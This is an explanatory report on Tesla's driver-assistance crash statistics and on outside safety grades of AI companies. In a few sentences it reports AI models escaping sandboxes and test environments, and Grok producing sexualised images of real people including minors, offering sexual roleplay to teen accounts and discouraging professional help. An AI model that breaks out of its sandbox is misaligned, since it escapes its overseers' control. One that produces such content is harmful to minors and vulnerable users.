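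Musk has also promised for years that Teslas would soon drive without supervision. In April 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis by the following year. Tesla's robotaxi service began in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human monitor. According to Electrek, Musk once indicated that six billion miles would be enough for safe unsupervised driving, but later raised the figure to 10 billion. In May 2026, Tesla still warned FSD users on its website that its features "do not make the vehicle autonomous", according to a Reuters investigation reprinted by Carrier Management (2026).

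### The safest car?

Four Tesla models are among the vehicles with the lowest overall probability of injury in the US government's crash tests, according to Teslarati.

In 2018 Tesla said its Model 3 had the lowest probability of injury of any car the government had ever tested. That October, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which runs the tests, told Tesla the claim was misleading and referred the matter to the Federal Trade Commission. NHTSA's frontal test represents a collision with a vehicle of similar weight, so the agency says people should use it only to compare cars within about 250 pounds of each other. Tesla's lawyers replied that the company had relied on NHTSA's own data.

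The disagreement was about ranking, and Tesla's high crash-test scores still stand. But crash tests measure how well a car protects people in a crash, not how often it crashes. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, points out that Tesla has a "lackluster" insurance record for injury and medical claims (Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*). Claims also depend on who drives the cars and where, so this record doesn't prove that the cars are badly designed, but it does make it hard to call them the safest on the road.

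### Highways and city streets

Comparing miles per crash can make a driving system look much safer than it is, because highways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose that humans have 0.25 crashes per million miles on highways and 1.0 in cities. If they drive 30% of their miles on highways, their overall rate is

0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.775.

Now suppose that people use a driver assistance system for 95% highway driving, and that it is exactly as safe as a human on each kind of road. Its overall rate is

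0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.2875.

In this invented example, the system looks 2.7 times safer than human drivers, although it hasn't prevented a single crash. A similar problem affected Tesla's figures for Autopilot. Tesla's early reports implied that cars using Autopilot crashed 43% less often than Teslas driven manually with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) used a separate study of drivers in the same models to estimate how much each group drove on different types of road. After he adjusted for this, the advantage shrank from 43% to 10%. He also adjusted for age, because middle-aged drivers crash less than very young or very old ones. This adjustment, based on surveys of Tesla owners, raised Tesla's reported crash rates by 11%.

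In January 2022, Tesla also revised its past safety reports, changing some of the figures that researchers had been using. It merged its two categories of driving without Autopilot and made other small adjustments (Goodall 2023, *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*).

Tesla's latest method, used in its European filing, is much better because it separates four kinds of road and compares FSD with people driving modern Teslas manually. The table covers North America from January to October 2025. A major collision is one in which an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys.

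| Kind of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD major collisions per million miles | Manual major collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Main road | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Busier town street | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local street | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |

Across all roads, the manual cars had about 2.5 times as many major collisions per mile as FSD. If FSD had covered the same mix of roads as the manual cars, and kept its own crash rate on each, the manual rate would have been about 1.9 times FSD's. Road mix explains part of FSD's advantage, but FSD's rate was also 40% to 69% lower on every kind of road. FSD had 382 major collisions in 1.9 billion miles, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

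Drivers' choices could explain more of the difference. Tesla acknowledges that it did not adjust for weather, traffic, time of day or route difficulty. People may turn FSD off in heavy snow or before an awkward junction, so the hardest miles would be counted as manual driving. For this to explain the whole difference, the manual miles would have to be almost twice as dangerous as the FSD miles on the same kind of road. That is a lot to attribute to drivers' choices, but nobody has measured their effect.

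Tesla tells European regulators to treat its results as "observational associations", not as proof that FSD caused the reduction. This is more accurate than what Tesla tells the American public, which is that the improvement in safety is "clear and undeniable".

Tesla's European tests add little evidence. Its engineers drove 793,000 miles with FSD in eight countries without a collision that Tesla attributed to the system. At North American rates, people driving Teslas themselves would average about 1.6 major or minor collisions over that distance, with a one in five chance of none. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports Tesla's September 2026 claim of 4.1 times fewer crashes over 63 million miles of customers' driving in Europe. That distance is about a thirtieth of the North American mileage in the table, so chance could affect the European result much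 more.

### Older cars, different crashes and missing seconds

Another problem with Tesla's comparison with the average US driver is vehicle age. The average American car is over 12 years old, and many cars that old lack automatic emergency braking, so a new car of any make should beat the average. Koopman calculated that using a manually driven modern Tesla as the baseline, instead of the average US car, reduced FSD's claimed advantage on highways from 5.9 times to 1.8.

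Tesla and the government also count different crashes. Tesla counts a collision as major if it sets off an airbag or similar device. For the US average, Tesla uses federal estimates of vehicles in crashes where at least one car was towed. A car can need towing even if its airbags didn't deploy, so the US total includes milder crashes. The two senators say Tesla could have used a separate federal category for airbag crashes. Reuters found that Tesla's statistics exaggerated FSD's advantage about threefold, according to Electrek's *Tesla's own AI trainers don't trust 'Full Self-Driving' or its safety stats*.

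Tesla argues that the tow-truck data are the closest match in severity, and that some of the errors may favour human drivers. NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage, and 32% of those with injuries, go unreported to the police. This is a fair point about police data in general, but Tesla did not use a national count for minor collisions. It took the ratio of minor to major collisions among its own manually driven cars and applied it to the US average for major ones, so its "US average" for minor collisions is partly based on Teslas.

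Another problem is how Tesla counts crashes that happen after the driver takes over. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. NHTSA's reporting rules use 30 seconds. A car at 65 miles an hour covers about 480 feet in five seconds, and a driver who takes over in a dangerous situation may struggle for longer than that before hitting something. If the crash comes six seconds after the takeover, Tesla counts it as manual driving, which lowers FSD's crash rate and raises the rate it is compared with.

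If the driver takes over and avoids the crash, nobody records a collision. Leaving out these cases is reasonable when Tesla is measuring a product that requires a driver, since the driver's attention is part of what makes it safe. But it means even a perfect study of supervised driving couldn't show how often the software would crash by itself.

Some of the worst crashes may be missing from Tesla's data. Tesla's cars report collisions automatically, but a violent impact can destroy the equipment that sends the report. Koopman says he knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had received no data. Tesla says it doesn't publish a separate death rate for FSD because its sensors can't tell whether somebody died. But the company could also identify deaths from lawsuits, insurance claims and its own reports to NHTSA.

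Koopman concluded in November 2025 that a fair comparison might or might not show that FSD is more dangerous than manual driving. In its filing, Tesla addresses some of his objections by separating more kinds of road and using modern Teslas for the main comparison. But it still uses the five-second rule, and outsiders still can't check the individual crashes.

Reuters also interviewed nine former Tesla employees who had labelled video from its cars to train the software. Seven said they would not trust FSD to drive them. They had seen it crash into a concrete wall and nearly hit children, according to the senators' summary. Labellers saw far more failures than an ordinary driver does, so we can't infer from their distrust how common the failures are. But their accounts suggest that Tesla had plenty of evidence about what goes wrong.

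### Has the record got worse?

*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla cars were in 236 crashes while using driver assistance in July 2026, a monthly record, and that four of the crashes were fatal. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified more deaths in federal records. These counts don't show that the systems have become more dangerous. FSD mileage grew about 4.5 times between 2024 and 2025, and more driving produces more crashes even if safety per mile stays the same.

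*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, argues that crashes have grown faster than mileage. It counts 950 driver assistance crashes with airbag deployment between January and September 2026. Such crashes rose 160% from the year before on highways and 186% elsewhere.

Here the change in road mix makes Tesla's crash rate look worse, because drivers have begun using FSD more in cities. Motorhead reports that the share of FSD miles driven on non-highway roads rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. At the crash rates in Tesla's European filing, that shift alone would raise the overall major collision rate by about 7%, even if the software were as safe as before on each type of road. A larger increase would need another explanation, such as less attentive drivers or worse software.

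### What regulators have found

In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and sent them a software update that added warnings. NHTSA finished the investigation that led to the recall in April 2024 and reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a part. After 20 cars with the update crashed, the agency opened another investigation into whether the update worked. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the fix and that drivers could easily turn that part off again.

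In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating how FSD performs in poor visibility. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect that glare, dust or similar conditions had impaired its cameras, or warned the driver only just before impact.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an improved warning system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, that improvement might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also believes Tesla may have under-reported such crashes, because limits in its data kept the company from identifying them consistently.

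In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation, which now covers about 3.2 million cars, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. Such upgrades often come before a recall, but NHTSA has not ordered one. The investigation was still active in July, when NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked for Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode. The agency could use those figures to calculate crash rates itself.

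NHTSA also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras. The title suggests that someone at Tesla thought radar made the cars safer, although it could refer to something narrower. If engineers warned that cameras alone would work poorly in glare or fog, the document would show whether Tesla knew of the danger before the crashes.

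In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into traffic violations committed while Full Self Driving was engaged. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) cites 58 reports of cars running red lights, entering oncoming lanes or making similar errors. The reports covered 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since acted to correct the problem.

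NHTSA accepts Tesla's position that the driver is responsible, but is asking whether FSD gives drivers enough time to intervene. Some complainants said the car had stopped at a red light, then started moving again while the light was still red. A driver who has seen the car stop correctly has little reason to expect that. NHTSA sent Tesla a detailed request for information in December 2025, and the case was one of three open federal investigations of FSD in March 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. Another concerned Tesla's crash reporting.

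### California and the Benavides case

California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers with the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. In December 2025 a judge found that Tesla's marketing had been deceptive and recommended suspending its licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before any suspension took effect. Rallies' *Tesla's FSD Logs 8.2B Miles with 7x Fewer Collisions* reports that Tesla dropped the Autopilot name from its marketing and avoided a suspension. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving.

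The names matter for safety because a driver who believes a car drives itself may stop watching the road. In Florida in 2019, a man using Autopilot dropped his phone and reached for it. His Tesla went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the vehicle with her boyfriend, and seriously injured him.

In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that the driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and that no car of that time could have prevented the crash. It said it would appeal. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

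One verdict can't show how often Autopilot fails, but the case revealed a problem with Tesla's records. Koopman writes that Tesla had claimed not to have a crash report that the car had sent to it. This may have been an honest mistake, but Tesla's published crash rates depend on the same kind of records.

### Robotaxis

A robotaxi has to drive without relying on a passenger to prevent crashes, so its record is a better test of the software. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, had human safety monitors on board and were in 14 crashes in their first eight months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) put the distance at about 800,000 miles, which works out to one crash every 57,000 miles. By Tesla's own figures, the average American driver has one minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis appear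 to crash four times as often.

This comparison is biased against Tesla because the federal order requires companies to report some very slight contacts, while Tesla counts a minor collision only if speed changes abruptly by at least 8 kilometres an hour. Against a rougher human estimate that includes unreported bumps, one per 200,000 miles, the robotaxis still crash about 3.5 times as often (EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026)). Fourteen crashes is a small sample, but allowing for chance alone, the true rate would be between one per 34,000 and one per 105,000 miles, still more frequent than that human estimate. The number of bumps human drivers have is a larger source of uncertainty than the small sample.

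On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had decided that the car met federal standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Cybercabs had eight crashes in about two months, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate without the cars' mileage.

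NHTSA is also considering whether to investigate a petition's claim that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three video links, and NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries.

### The comparison with Waymo

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has a far longer record without human drivers. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. That would make its cars between five and six times safer by this measure, which is close to some of Tesla's claims for FSD, but Waymo's cars had no one at the wheel.

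Waymo's comparison with human drivers is also more careful. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who all work for Waymo, used public crash and mileage data from four states to calculate human crash rates for several urban areas. They separated highways from other streets and grouped crashes by severity. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but other researchers can repeat the calculation with the same public data.

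Even so, Fortune (2026) reported that David Zipper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote in early 2026 that we don't yet know whether robotaxi trips are safer than equivalent trips with human drivers. Crash rates also leave out some dangers. The senators' letter cites a report that five Waymo cars blocked emergency workers during a shooting, an incident that would not appear in any count of injury crashes.

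Tesla discloses much less than Waymo. The senators say Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of its driver assistance crashes from the public version of federal reports, calling them confidential business information. A redacted report may confirm that someone died with Autopilot or FSD engaged but leave out what the car did. Other companies in the same market publish detailed descriptions, which weakens any argument Tesla could make that doing so would help its competitors.

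Tesla has disclosed more in at least one robotaxi case. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a readable description from September 2026 of a car in Dallas that drove over a pothole at about 29 miles an hour, after which a passenger later reported seeking medical care. Descriptions like this let outsiders distinguish hitting a pothole from hitting a pedestrian. To calculate a crash rate, they would also need the robotaxis' mileage, which federal rules don't require companies to supply. The senators have asked NHTSA to require it from every company.

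## How do outside graders rank the companies, and what do the grades prove?

AI models have no equivalent of crashes per mile for cars, so anyone comparing the companies' safety has to rely partly on other people's judgement. Several outside groups now publish grades for the companies. Anthropic usually ranks first and xAI at or near the bottom, although the groups assess quite different things.

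### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders can test a model before its release. They gave the evidence to seven reviewers who work on AI or its governance, including Robert Trager, who co-authored two of the race models described earlier.

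The indicators belong to six domains. Reviewers graded the domains that matched their expertise and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute turned their letter grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
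|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

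Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, finished ahead of xAI, scoring 0.88 and 0.87. DeepSeek, also Chinese, and the French company Mistral came last with 0.47 and 0.33. xAI is now seventh of nine. In December 2025 it was fourth of eight, ahead of Meta (Fortune, 2025).

xAI's overall F is less secure than its low position. The institute appears to round scores down to the next letter, and a D- is worth 0.7, so xAI missed one by 0.05. Suppose five reviewers graded each domain. If one of them raised xAI by a full letter in one domain, its overall score would rise by 1/5 ÷ 6, or about 0.03. Two such changes would have turned the F into a D-. To reach Anthropic's score, xAI would have needed all five reviewers to raise it by about two full letters in every domain.

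### What the reviewers objected to

Reviewers gave xAI a failing grade on current harms because Grok had made sexualised images of real people, including minors. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in the company's risk assessment, such as a lack of data on whether its models could speed up AI research. Reviewers gave xAI some credit for the threat scenarios and thresholds in its framework. But they found that the framework gave nobody clear authority over releases and had no rule connecting a failed test to a decision, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1, which exceeded the company's own limit, supports that criticism. The institute also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The company did better than Google DeepMind and Meta on system prompts because it had published some of its own.

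The reviewers stopped collecting evidence 27 days before xAI's current framework took effect, and before the model cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 came out. The new framework would probably not have satisfied the reviewers, since it still doesn't identify who approves a release and no longer contains numerical limits. The cards might have helped the company's grade, because SpaceXAI reported more tests in them. The leaders' grades are also out of date, since they don't reflect the escape of an OpenAI model from its sandbox in August or the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that autumn.

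Anthropic led every domain except risk assessment, where OpenAI scored highest for its wider range of tests and its work with outside testers. But Future of Life Institute reviewers found that none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on its main model. In such a trial, researchers measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. The reviewers also thought no company had a credible plan for controlling the systems it was trying to build.

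Reviewers objected to the weakened pause pledges and to Anthropic's military work, including its reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic had earlier given up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model. xAI, by contrast, has committed to military work "without ideological constraints".

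### Graders that measure other things

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades what companies promise in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, most of them adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%. The standard is deliberately demanding, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored just over 50%.

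xAI matched Google DeepMind on identifying risks (22% each) and on analysing them (21% each), and did slightly better on governance. It fell behind on risk treatment, the measures that keep a danger under control, where it scored 5% and Google DeepMind 27%. Meta finished just above Google DeepMind partly because it used fewer phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Firm wording deserves credit, since outsiders can hold a company to it. But Stelling and colleagues did not assess whether companies kept their promises, so a company can score well with a promise it later breaks.

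xAI came last of six companies in SaferAI's first ratings in 2024, scoring 0 out of 5, according to *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. Those ratings also covered companies' actual testing, so they can't be compared with the later percentages. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026. The 2025 scores predate Anthropic's rewritten policy and xAI's current framework.

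A team from Stanford and other universities grades companies on openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked whether 13 companies disclosed each of 100 items about their main models, from the training data to the effects on society. IBM scored 95. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

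Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, which covers Grok 3, gives xAI no points on the 20 items about training data. xAI got a point for disclosing that it owned the computers it used. It had also announced that Grok 3 used ten times the computing power of earlier leading models, but it got no point for that because it didn't give the amount.

Transparency scores measure how much a company discloses, including its energy use and the pay of people who label data. A low score therefore doesn't mean a model is dangerous, and IBM's 95 doesn't make its models the safest. But secrecy makes a company's safety claims harder to check. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported that xAI shared nothing about its model's risks or what it did to reduce them. That was fair for Grok 3, but xAI has since published safety results for later models.

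Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises families, tests products instead of reading policies. For its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), testers with accounts for users aged 13 to 17 used Grok's app, website and X account between November 2025 and January 2026. They rated Grok's risk "Unacceptable".

Grok's website didn't check ages, and the app accepted whatever age a user entered. Even in Kids Mode, Grok used sexually violent language. In long conversations, a red panda character meant for teenagers began answering in the voices of adult characters and gave testers access to sexual roleplay. Grok also "diagnosed" mental illnesses and discouraged people from getting professional help. After the January restrictions, Common Sense Media testers could still easily make revealing fakes with a free account.

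Nobody could have found these faults by reading xAI's framework. But the testers gave examples rather than failure rates, and the assessment covers only Grok, so it can't show how rivals would have done on the same tests.

Among the five American companies in the first table, the three comparative rankings agree at the top and the bottom:

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI, 2025 | Stanford, December 2025 |
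|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Meta | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Which companies rank in the middle depends on the measure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the safeguards on Claude and GPT models withstood its attacks, while those on Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

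The agreement is also weaker evidence than three separate rankings would be, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the frameworks domain, though its own reviewers decided the grades. SaferAI also has a disclosed conflict of interest, because it helped write the framework of G42, which came third in SaferAI's 2025 ratings.

### Do companies get better grades for answering questions?

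The Future of Life Institute sent every company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, and they took the top five places. xAI did not reply, for the first time since the first edition.

Answering can directly help a company's grade, because the company can describe policies it hasn't published. Meta and Google DeepMind supplied some details of their whistleblowing arrangements this way. xAI may have whistleblowing arrangements that the reviewers never saw. But replying doesn't guarantee a good grade. Z.ai replied and finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't reply.

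The effect of companies' effort is clearer in Stanford's index. After the companies saw their draft scores and responded, the average rose by almost 10 points, and one company gained 19. Of the 23 companies that Wan and colleagues contacted, only seven agreed to prepare a report. One that refused said it wasn't an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. xAI sent no report, but that doesn't fully explain its score of 14, because Anthropic didn't send one either and still finished in the middle group.

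A company can also lose marks by being open. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing fitted with internal use of its models, and it admitted that some testing ended only after staff were already using a model widely. The reviewers criticised this practice. A rival that did the same could have avoided that criticism by not disclosing it. The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful.

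### Weights and conflicts of interest

Reviewers choose how to weight the indicators, which can change a grade considerably. Suppose a company earns a B, worth 3, on eight of the nine indicators for current harms and an F, worth 0, for its handling of serious incidents. It scores 2.67 with equal weights, but 1.5 if a reviewer gives incidents half the total weight. Both choices are defensible. Grades would be more consistent under a formula, but good benchmark results could then cancel out a disaster.

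The institute keeps individual grades confidential, which protects reviewers from pressure, but readers can't tell whether an average of 2.0 came from five reviewers who all gave a C or from reviewers who sharply disagreed. The other two rankings are easier to check. SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 of its scores. Two people separately scored each item in Stanford's index and agreed 89% of the time.

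Some indicators measure a company's opinions more than its precautions. One is whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A company could reject that policy and still test its models well. This indicator is unlikely to have determined any company's rank, because it is one of 37.

Musk signed the institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause, but nothing about the F suggests that this helped his company. A less obvious conflict of interest involves the Center for AI Safety, which supplied some of the benchmarks for current harms. Devin Kim, who now runs the centre, is suing xAI, while Dan Hendrycks, who helped create the centre's collection of benchmarks, has advised xAI on safety. The first link could bias the grade against xAI and the second in its favour, but the reviewers cited the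 images, not a benchmark, as their reason for failing xAI in that domain.

### Have the grades predicted or changed anything?

In December 2025 the institute gave xAI a D and ranked it fourth, above Meta. Within weeks, Grok was posting millions of sexualised images, according to the estimates described earlier. The D was a sign of general weakness, but neither the grade nor the ranking pointed to this specific failure. The F in July didn't predict it either, because reviewers gave that grade partly in response to the images. Part of xAI's fall may also come from a change in method, since the institute had added two indicators to the current harms domain, on serious incidents and military use.

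Companies with good grades have still had serious incidents. Models from the two highest-ranked companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have broken out of test environments, although these companies may look harder for such problems and report more of them.

To test whether the grades predict harm, researchers would have to compare them with the companies' incident rates after each edition, but eight or nine companies make a very small sample. With eight, the correlation between a company's rank and its later incidents would have to be about 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

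The best evidence that grading changes conduct comes from Stanford's index. Its average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, and companies disclosed new information on about 17 items each. Some set up internal procedures for preparing their reports. The average fell to 41 in 2025, but the two latest averages aren't directly comparable because Wan and colleagues had made the test harder, with 55 new items and only nine left unchanged. Still, some companies did become more secretive, including AI21 Labs, which stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used in training. The share of contacted companies that agreed to send reports also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

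Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31 in 2025, after it released its Llama 4 model without a technical report. By the following summer it had published a more detailed safety framework and run more tests, and it rose from sixth to fourth in the AI Safety Index. Poor grades may have contributed to these improvements, but Meta had also changed its leadership, and legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching. Meta weakened its promise to pause during the same period, so a higher rank doesn't mean that every safety practice got better.

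The institute advised xAI in July to build a substantial safety team. Musk has since agreed to form an internal team under the White House accord, but companies with much better grades accepted the same terms, so government pressure is the more likely cause. Evidence of the graders' influence would be clearer if xAI adopted a recommendation that the accord doesn't cover, such as a published rule that a failed test blocks a release.
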